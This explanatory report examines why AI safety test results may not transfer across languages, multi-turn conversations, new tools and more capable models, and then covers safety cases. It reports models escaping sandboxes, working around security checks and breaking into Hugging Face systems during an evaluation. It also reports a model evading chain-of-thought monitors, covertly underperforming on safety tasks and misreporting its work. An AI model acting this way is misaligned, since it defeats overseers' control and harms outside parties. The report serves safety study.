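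Llama's steady figures are misleading because it fetched 96% of the pages for Igbo requests, compared with 64% for English ones, but a smaller share of its answers were harmful. The small models gave harmful answers less often, mainly on requests they did not understand. The researchers also had four small models answer in Chinese or Hindi. Of the answers that were not harmful, only 40% were genuine refusals, and in 51.5% the model said it had difficulty with the language or wrote something unusable. Safety that depends on a model's poor grasp of a language could disappear once the model learns that language better.

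A model might also fetch more pages in Igbo because it uses tools more freely in that language. The researchers checked this by giving the four commercial models harmless requests. The models fetched about 95% of the pages for these requests in both languages, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they were worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

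The language of the page mattered much less than the language of the request. Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers in the eight models with directly comparable results. Requiring the commercial models to answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4% on matched requests, mainly in Chinese and Hindi.

The fetching rates are more reliable than the harm rates, because the researchers observed the tool calls directly but relied on GPT-4o to judge the answers. Native speakers gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o on a five-point scale 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. For the languages with less text online, Nawal and colleagues had to rely on automated checks. The rise in fetching for Igbo was still 23 percentage points when they kept only the most faithful translations, so poor translation does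 not explain the main result.

There is evidence of the same problem in ordinary chat. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and 35% to 55% in four West African languages. These figures are rough because, with 14 requests per language, one answer changes the rate by seven percentage points. Nawal and colleagues found a smaller change in the same model, which fetched 48% of the pages for harmful requests in Igbo and 39.5% in English.

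A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may still represent it as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often in languages with less training data, although researchers could often still identify these requests from the models' activations. This fits the earlier evidence that representing a request as harmful and refusing it are partly separate.

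### Longer conversations

Most refusal tests score one reply to one message. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which draws on the company's own experience of testing, recommends testing whole conversations, because users often extract harmful information gradually and a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and react to each reply. According to Business Standard, a conversation fails if any reply in it is inappropriate.

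Anthropic also criticises the refusal rate itself. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, but it would fail a person in crisis who needs support and directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, the best reply often helps with a legitimate request and leaves out the dangerous details. The refusal rate could therefore be the same in two settings and still measure safety poorly in both. Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals together.

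Cisco compared single prompts with conversations on 15 commercial models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the company used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 prompts, or about 4.8 each.

An attacker who can try several times will succeed more often even if each attempt is no more likely to work than the first, just as an agent that takes more actions is more likely to fail at least once. The last column of the table shows the success rate expected from repeated attempts alone, calculated from Cisco's single-prompt rates and 4.8 independent prompts per conversation. For GPT-5.4, this gives 1 − 0.973^4.8 ≈ 12%. The comparison assumes that Cisco counted each conversation as one success or failure.

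| Model | Attacks that succeeded, single prompts | Attacks that succeeded, conversations | Expected from repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

For Claude and Grok, extra attempts could account for nearly all of the increase. GPT-5.4's rate is about twice what extra attempts alone would produce, so something else about the conversations probably made it more vulnerable. The estimate is rough because the conversations varied in length, did not simply repeat the single prompts, and numbered only about 100 per model.

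Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation rate of all 15 models, at about 8%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). A buyer who ranked the models by their single-prompt results would have missed this. The ranking also depends on how the customer configures a model. For example, turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversation rate from 88.3% to 43.5%.

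Showing a model the same claim inside a conversation and by itself tests more directly whether the conversation changes its judgement. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, used simulated users who expressed delusional beliefs. The models affirmed claims in conversation that they criticised correctly in isolation. When told to be honest, a model disagreed to some extent but returned to affirming the claims within a few turns. The samples were small, and Luthra ran most of the experiments on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. He suggests, but did not test, that a model's earlier agreement influences its later replies.

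If he is right, a conversation's content matters more than its length. That would also fit Sun and colleagues' finding that agents became safer after a series of ordinary tasks. If the insurer's testers started every test with the assistant's memory empty, they would not learn whether a mistaken agreement in its notes affects later sessions.

### Where safety carried over

Safety behaviour changed little in several of these experiments. GPT-4o kept refusing when it received a list of actions and the goal stayed in the user's message. Qwen and MiniCPM refused requests written in an image or spoken aloud nearly as reliably as requests sent as text. Translating only the web page had no consistent effect on harmful answers. In each case, the model received the whole request in one piece and in a form it could understand well, and only the request's presentation or the material around it changed.

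This pattern comes from a few experiments, and it has exceptions. Chinese text is common on the web, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched pages for 24% of harmful requests in Chinese, close to the 21% for English. Yet the Chinese requests ended in a harmful answer about twice as often, because the model refused less often after reading the page.

Sometimes a comparison between models carries over from tests to real use even though the rates of misbehaviour do not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated their misbehaviour. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI is still extending its tests to other scaffolds and longer interactions, and Cisco's results give reason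 to doubt that rankings will hold in those settings.

The evidence is strongest for language, where it covers ten models and includes harmless requests as a comparison. It is weakest for scaffolds, where the only detailed breakdown comes from one older model.

| Change | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to web agent | Clear refusals fell from 100% to 53% | Weak on size: one model, ten requests. Newer models show a gap in the same direction |
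| Typed text to the same words as image, speech or video | Little change, with about 97% refused | Moderate: 520 requests, but two small models |
| Whole request to one divided between media | Refusals fell to about 75% and 50% | Moderate for the drop, weak for its cause |
| English to another request language | Pages fetched for harmful requests rose from 47% to 67% | Strong for fetching, moderate for harmful answers |
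| Single prompt to conversation | From 34 points fewer successful attacks (Nova Micro) to 55 points more (Gemini 3 Pro) | Moderate: 15 models, but different prompts and about 100 conversations each |

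## Why a safety result may not survive a rise in capability

Suppose the insurer's supplier retires the assistant's model and offers a more capable one. The engineers leave the mailbox, browser, instructions and filter as they were in September. The setting has still changed, because the model's capability is part of it, and all of the company's test results come from the old model.

### The same refusals and more harm

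The share of harmful requests that end in completed harm depends on how often an agent refuses and how often it succeeds when it does not:

harm rate = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate

The success rate covers only the requests that the agent did not refuse. If an agent refuses 80% of harmful requests and succeeds at 10% of the rest, its harm rate is 0.2 × 10% = 2%. If a more capable agent also refuses 80% but succeeds at 80% of the rest, its harm rate is 16%. A tester who compared only the refusal rates would find no difference between the two agents.

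To keep the harm rate at 2%, the new model would have to refuse 97.5% of harmful requests. In Hahm and colleagues' web test, Qwen's gains in skill outweighed its extra refusals.

Safety can also improve more than skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests with malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the success rate of the model's defences rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. The new agent, released in September 2026, would have to meet about 18 times as many hidden instructions to produce as many failures as before, which could happen if companies gave it much longer jobs.

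The formula counts every completed harm equally, although a more capable model may also do more damage each time it succeeds. It leaves out harm that an agent causes while doing benign tasks.

### Inability that looks like restraint

A propensity evaluation can only measure choices the model is able to make. Testers might want to know whether an assistant would spend several days working around a rule that blocks its task. If the model loses track of its plan after an hour, they will correctly record no violations, but that result depends on a weakness the next model may not have.

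Counting attempted violations as well as completed ones helps only partly. If an agent tries to open a forbidden file and fails, the attempt is some evidence of its tendencies. But an agent that never finds a route to the file makes no attempt, and more tests of the same agent cannot show what it would do if it found one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to it. When earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems), they "would simply stop and return to the user", but the new model often kept trying.

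In one internal test, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for them to be posted publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step after failing to find a way out, which suggests that they would also have broken the rule if they could.

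In another case, the model looked for private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and openly stated that it was doing so.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI says that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss a persistent model's unwanted actions, and that many safeguards check one action at a time. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs.

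OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

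Tests designed for shorter tasks did not establish how this model would behave over long ones. The case does not show how much of the difference came from capability, because the new model was also trained for long tasks and had more time to work. OpenAI gives no failure rates. The replay is weaker evidence than a test on new situations because it reused known failures, which the model might not have repeated even without the safeguards.

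### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, it found evidence linking its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

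In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its new deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. According to its August technical report, the agents ran without the company's production system prompts or its "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls. OpenAI's good record since restoring access to the long-horizon model came from a setting with safeguards, so it did not apply to this test.

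Underestimating the model also played a part. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated it. A developer with an outdated view of a model's capability can therefore give it too few safeguards as well as too few tests.

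After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the production scaffold and system prompt, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. The result is preliminary, and the report attributes the production setup to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. If the figure is right, the incident is a poor guide to how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves for customers, and its record with customers would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the research setting.

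The difficulty of the tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93% / 198) ÷ (7% / 700) ≈ 47

Agents also used the message board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some of the reasoning limits were far higher than those in its products. A test with easier tasks and less time to reason might have found very little of this behaviour.

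Greater capability may reveal a tendency that earlier models already had, or the training that produces the capability may create a new one. OpenAI found evidence of new tendencies in the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded it for probing its environment in ways OpenAI did not intend, and this probing became more common during one of the training runs. An earlier model could therefore have been genuinely restrained even if its successor was not.

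The incident does not show how much capability alone contributed, because the safeguards, tasks, time limits and contact between agents also differed from those in OpenAI's products.

### Safeguards tested against a weaker model

A safeguard's test results also depend on the model it has to stop. If a monitor stops a share *d* of the harm that an agent would otherwise complete, the rate of harm that remains is

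(1 − refusal rate) × success rate × (1 − *d*)

Suppose the monitor stops 90% of the harm from both models in the first example. Then 0.2% of harmful requests to the older model still lead to harm, and 1.6% of those to the newer one. If the newer model is also better at avoiding detection, and the monitor stops only 60% of its harm, its rate rises to 6.4%. That is 32 times the older model's rate, although both models refuse 80% of harmful requests.

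OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra has more control over that text than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to.

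These tests are a good reason not to assume that a monitor will catch as much of Astra's misbehaviour as it caught of Sol's. However, they only show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may not match its behaviour in real use. Suppose it recognises a share *q* of test runs. The misbehaviour rate that testers observe is

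*m*_test = *q* × *m*_aware + (1 − *q*) × *m*_unaware

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, then *m*_unaware = *m*_test / (1 − *q*), where *m*_unaware is the misbehaviour rate in unrecognised runs, *m*_test is the rate across all test runs, and *q* is the share of test runs the model recognises. An observed rate of 1% would mean a rate of 2% in unrecognised runs if the model recognised half of the tests, and 10% if it recognised nine out of ten. The unrecognised runs are the better guide to real use, but testers rarely know *q* because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

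The error can also go the other way, as it did in OpenAI's study of whether models respect warnings.

Apollo, an outside organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra, found higher rates of evaluation awareness and, Transformer reports, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary in which OpenAI reports still more signs of awareness in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If awareness keeps rising, the same low rate of misbehaviour will be weaker evidence of good behaviour with each new model.

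OpenAI also tested how a task's apparent purpose affects Astra's work by giving it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the results. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this difference.

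This experiment did not test whether Astra recognised that it was being evaluated, and it is unclear why the model underperformed. Marcus Williams, who commented on the results for the researchers, suggested that Astra may regard the tasks as suspect without openly refusing them. Whatever the cause, a capability evaluation can underestimate a model that quietly underperforms on certain tasks. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, so reading it would not reliably have revealed the underperformance.

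### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

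NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. An agent that gives up early has fewer opportunities to exceed its instructions, so this improvement may be connected to the new failures. The earlier models that stopped at the sandbox's limits also fit this explanation, but OpenAI has not published results that would test it.

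GPT-6.1 Astra performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The article adds that the original report did not name the evaluations. The older model's approval therefore could not be relied on for the new model, even though the version number had changed only slightly. OpenAI tested the new model separately and found the problem before release.

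Without the test names or scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the model was or whether greater capability was the cause. The decision also depended on OpenAI's standard for release, which Jain called extremely high in a statement quoted in Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*.

### Whether more capable models follow rules better

A more capable model may also be safer, because it can understand a complicated rule, remember it for longer and recognise harm that a weaker model would miss. OpenAI's long-horizon model stayed within its instructions for longer after the company trained it to remember them, which is direct evidence that improving capability can improve safety.

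OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra also support this view. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged higher-severity misbehaviour about half as often in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

However, such trends are difficult to follow over several generations of models. OpenAI cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A single card compares models on the same tests, but those tests may favour the newest model. For its tests of known jailbreaks, OpenAI used prompts that other models had generated to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were expected to score low. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely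 that Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks. The older models were still at a disadvantage.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite trend. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) reports the institute's results for three successive OpenAI models in a simulated environment. GPT-6 Astra developed and tested an unauthorised attack at a rate of 38.8%, more than four times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.5 was near zero, although the institute tested that model fewer times.

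Developing and testing an attack also takes skill, so GPT-5.5's low rate could mean either that it respected the limits or that it could not have built the attack anyway. These explanations would be easier to separate if the institute reported how often each model tried to attack, as well as how far it got.

OpenAI's coding tasks and the institute's simulation are different settings, so both results may be correct. Astra could break fewer rules than Sol in ordinary coding work and still be more likely to attack when a task offers the opportunity.

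| Comparison | Change in the newer model | Did both models face the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, coding simulation | About half as many higher-severity flags | Yes, in OpenAI's simulation of internal work |
| Earlier GPT models to GPT-6 Astra, known jailbreaks | More refusals | Yes, but the prompts targeted earlier models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, simulated attacks | More than four times the rate of developing and testing an attack | Yes, but success also required skill |
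| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse in two safety evaluations | Unknown, because the reports do not identify the tests |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports | Apparently, but the newer model showed more evaluation awareness |

These comparisons do not support a general rule that capability makes models safer or less safe. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the limitations in the model's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Good scores from the supplier would give the insurer reason to expect fewer violations in routine office work. They would be much less informative about jobs that the old assistant always abandoned halfway, because the insurer has never seen how an assistant behaves in the second half of those jobs.

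## Safety cases: which claims a new affordance breaks

The March approval memo reported one result, a high refusal rate, and did not explain what that implied about safety. In a safety case, the insurer would have to write out every step from its test results to the conclusion that the assistant is safe enough. Engineers who later wanted to add a mailbox could then check which steps assumed the assistant didn't have one.

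### How developers build a safety case

Buhl and colleagues identify four components of a safety case. The objective is the top claim about an outcome, such as keeping the probability of serious harm below a limit. The arguments break this claim into sub-claims that together imply it. The evidence supports the most specific sub-claims. The scope sets out the conditions: what the system consists of, who can use it and how, which safeguards are running, and what else the developer has assumed. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, so the developer can't just list its tests or show that it followed good practice.

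In an illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/*n* approximation, it would take some 30 million years of operation without such an event to establish this from the safety record alone, so the case depends almost entirely on its argument. Its scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and for some additional training. Once the gains exceed the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case.

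In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) break claims down in two main ways. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. For example, "the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a separate claim about each type of attack, with a side-claim that the list of types is complete. Substitution replaces a hard-to-test claim with one about something similar. "The system is poor at finding software flaws" might become "the system failed a set of flaw-finding tasks", with a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions are representative. The template also records defeaters, which are specific reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

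A new affordance can undermine both the side-claim that a safety case lists every way the assistant could cause harm and the side-claim that the test represents the deployment. Access to a mailbox, for example, adds ways to cause harm that the list may omit, and it makes a chat test less representative of the assistant's work. The second side-claim is the transfer assumption, which justifies substituting a claim about the test for a claim about the deployment. The writers of a safety case have to state this assumption where reviewers can challenge it.

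### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts safety arguments into four categories and illustrates each with a reason to believe that a diamond will not be stolen. The potential thief could be an infant who is unable to steal it, a robber in jail who cannot reach it, or someone who does not steal. The fourth reason is that the head of the security service says the diamond is secure.

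An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In principle, a new tool cannot break this argument, because the claim already covers systems with that tool, but the evidence for the claim is limited to what was tested. The argument assumes that testers have thought of the strategies that an attacker or the system might use, have chosen tasks that stand in for those strategies, and are roughly as good as real users at building scaffolds. All three assumptions depend on the system's affordances. The developer must also show that the system will not gain the capability during deployment, which is harder if it can learn or keep notes. Clymer and colleagues expect testers to miss the best scaffold, so they ask for a safety margin, meaning that the system should fail at much easier versions of the dangerous task.

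A control argument is an argument that the system cannot cause the harm given the restrictions around it. Its premises are that those restrictions are in place and that neither the system nor its users can get past them. Any new affordance could make these premises false. For instance, an argument from isolation depends on the system having only a few well-monitored channels to the outside, and a browser adds another. The ability to run code may also let the system attack the monitor itself.

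A trustworthiness argument claims that the system would not cause the harm even if it could. The developer must show that the system has behaved well in a wide variety of circumstances and will continue to do so throughout its deployment. The claim about continued good behavior fails easily when affordances change, because the system then meets circumstances that nobody evaluated. A deployed system also processes far more inputs than its testers tried, so it can fail in rare ways that testing missed. Clymer and colleagues suggest designs in which other AI systems keep a faulty one in check. But if the new mailbox lets copies of an assistant write to one another, a fault in one copy could spread to the copies that were supposed to catch it.

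A deference argument relies on the judgement of an AI adviser that is at least as reliable as human experts. The developer has to show that the adviser is this reliable for the kind of system under review, because an adviser with a good record of judging chatbots may be poor at judging agents. The adviser's own tools can also make it less reliable. If it reads mail from strangers, for example, they could manipulate it. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered AI systems far from credible enough for this role.

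The insurer's March approval included the claim "The assistant cannot email a customer's file to a stranger." This claim relied on a restriction, the lack of a mailbox, so it belongs to a control argument even though it sounds like an inability claim. The model may have been quite capable of writing and addressing the email. When the engineers add a mailbox, they remove the restriction and the claim fails at once, whereas a well-tested inability claim might survive.

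Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as systems become more capable. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives a reason why developers would have to move beyond inability and then control. Both arguments require the system's capabilities to stay below some level, and control arguments also require human testers to find attacks at least as good as the system's own. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that can no longer be covered by an inability argument, because its developers can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or undermine monitoring. A new affordance can push a developer through the same sequence even if the model doesn't change.

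### A cyber safety case, step by step

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument, which is meant to show that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, regardless of its safeguards.

The developer starts by dividing cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, it writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to cover at least the easiest attacks, because a system that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. A new tool can leave this set of risk models incomplete. The template focuses on attackers who get help from the system, and Goemans and colleagues leave autonomous systems to later work. If a chatbot gains a browser and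 can run code, the developer may need to add a risk model in which the system itself is the attacker.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks to stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters. The developer has to show that the AI system cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without the AI system, ideally from experiments.

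A new tool can make these exercises less suitable. Finding the faulty file in a folder is a reasonable test for a chatbot that reads code, but a weaker one for an agent that can probe a live server. The scores of unaided people remain valid, because giving the assistant a tool does not change what people can do on their own.

The developer then chooses how to run the evaluation. People can attempt the exercises with the system's help through a chat window, or an agent built on the model can attempt them alone. Goemans and colleagues want both covered where the risk model calls for it, because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent, and it might do better than the same attacker using the chatbot. A new scaffold has its most obvious effect at this step.

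Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises alone and apprentices solve 30%. If non-experts solve 15% with the chatbot, the claim holds, because the system has helped them but has not brought them to apprentice level. If an agent built on the same model solves 45%, the claim fails. A developer that had tested only the chatbot would have reported the 15% and missed the agent's result.

Finally, the developer has to show that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a weak test. The developer might have put too little effort into elicitation, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. For the most skilled attackers, the template calls for repeated attempts with better prompts, tools such as a browser, scaffolds and additional training, until further effort brings little gain. The developer should also watch public leaderboards for better scaffolds, although some people who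 find them have reasons to keep them secret. A stricter pass mark gives some protection against a scaffold nobody has seen, but in the example, a limit of 20% would be only ten percentage points below apprentice level. GPT-4 Turbo's gain on buffer overflows with a new scaffold was many times larger than that margin.

The template covers novel attacks in a separate branch, because no one can write a proxy task for an unforeseen attack. This branch relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

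### The insurer's case, claim by claim

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two steps from established safety engineering that an engineer has to take before arguing that a system is safe. The engineer decides what counts as the system by drawing a boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for, then states the environmental conditions in which the system should be safe. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks that nobody addresses, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for things it cannot control.

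In March, the insurer could have drawn the boundary around the model, the filter and the chat window. The top claim would have been that the assistant poses no unacceptable risk to customers, staff or company systems when employees use it through that window. In September, the boundary has to include the mailbox, the browser, the place where code runs and the stored notes. Strangers who send mail remain outside the boundary, but the case must now cover their messages.

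The table lists ten claims that the March case would have needed. "Kept" means the old evidence still supports the claim. "Test again" means the claim may be true, but the old evidence no longer shows it. "Void" means the claim depended on a fact that is not true in the new setting.

| Claim in March | Status in September | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the version that the company approved | Kept | None of the new affordances alters the weights |
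| An employee who types a blatantly harmful request into the old chat window gets a refusal | Kept | The window's setting is the same, provided it has no tools and no access to the new notes |
| The filter stops most disguised harmful requests from employees | Test again | The filter is the same, but employees now describe whole jobs instead of asking single questions |
| The assistant declines harmful work | Test again | Models that refuse a request in chat sometimes carry it out with tools |
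| The assistant cannot produce working attack code | Test again | It can now run its code, read the error and try again |
| The assistant cannot send customer data outside the company | Void | The mailbox and the browser both provide a way out |
| A person reads every output before it takes effect | Void | The scaffold sends mail and runs code without waiting for a reader |
| Only employees can put text in front of the model | Void | Strangers write emails and web pages that the assistant reads |
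| A mistake ends with the conversation | Void | The assistant can save it in its notes and use it again |
| The list of ways the assistant could cause harm is complete | Void | The list has no entries for hidden instructions, misdirected mail or faulty notes |

The engineers can keep the claim that the assistant refuses harmful requests in the old chat window, because that setting still exists alongside the new one. But they cannot use it to support the broader claim that the assistant declines harmful work, which also covers mail, web pages and code.

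Now that the assistant can send mail, more testing cannot restore the claim that it "cannot send customer data outside the company". The engineers have to replace it, probably with a control claim, which might be that the assistant cannot send data to any address that is not on an approved list. To support this, they would have to configure the mail server to reject other addresses, stop the browser from submitting forms or uploading files to unapproved sites, and cut the code environment off from the network. They would then test whether the assistant can get round these measures. If even one route stays open, the new claim is false. The new claim is also narrower than the old one, because the assistant could still send the wrong customer's file to an approved broker.

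Some harms can occur only when the assistant has two of the new affordances. An email from a stranger might contain an instruction that the assistant copies into its notes and follows three weeks later, when nobody connects the action with the email. Testers who examined mailbox access and memory separately, each with the other switched off, would miss this harm.

The insurer could keep more of its March case by adding the affordances in stages. If it added only the memory, the claims about strangers' text and outgoing data would still hold. It would have to drop the claim that a mistake ends with the conversation, add an entry to the list of harms, and extend the refusal tests to conversations that start with saved notes.

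Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and they suggest assigning probabilities instead. Suppose the insurer was 95% confident in each of the ten claims in March. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If they are not independent, the chance lies between 50% and 95%. In September, the chance that the original ten are all true is zero, because some are known to be false. If the engineers replace the five void claims with new ones that deserve 95% confidence, but are only 70% confident in the three claims they have yet to test again, the result is

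0.95^7 × 0.7^3 ≈ 24%

Both figures measure how far the argument should be relied on, not the probability that the assistant is safe, since a system can be safe even if one step in the argument for it is wrong. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on the acceptable level of risk, because they think linking it to evaluation results would suggest more precision than anyone has yet. The same caution applies to putting numbers on a company's confidence in its own claims. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that three untested claims can undermine an otherwise sound argument.

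### Keeping the argument up to date

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, in which developers tie claims to monitored indicators and reopen the argument when an indicator changes. Goemans and colleagues' plan for novel attacks similarly includes monitoring, a written procedure for revising the case and an emergency shutdown. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certification if new evidence invalidates the case. They also limit each case to a fixed deployment window, after which the developer needs a new assessment.

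The system's configuration is the most useful indicator for new affordances. The insurer could list the tools, permissions and data sources attached to the assistant, and record which of them each claim depends on. When an engineer adds a browser, the insurer can then reopen the claims about outgoing data and strangers' text before the assistant uses it. The insurer can use the model's version number in the same way for claims about the weights.

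Behaviour is harder to monitor. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 jobs a week and attempts an average of one forbidden tool call, which the system blocks. The insurer will reopen the case if it sees five or more attempts in a week. If attempts are independent, a false alarm will occur about once in five years. But if the true rate triples to three a week, each week has only an 18% chance of reaching five, so the alarm will take more than five weeks on average, and the assistant will make about 16 forbidden attempts in that time. A threshold of three would detect the change in under two weeks on average but cause a false alarm about every twelve weeks.

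Goemans and colleagues point out that harm can happen before monitoring detects it and the developer responds. They also expect developers to have strong incentives not to shut a system down. A company that releases its model's weights publicly cannot withdraw them, so its safety case has to anticipate more before release. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing when a single failure would be severe, such as the loss of the insurer's whole customer database. It is much better suited to the insurer's minor errors.

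### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Training is also a setting in which models can have considerable affordances, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

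OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

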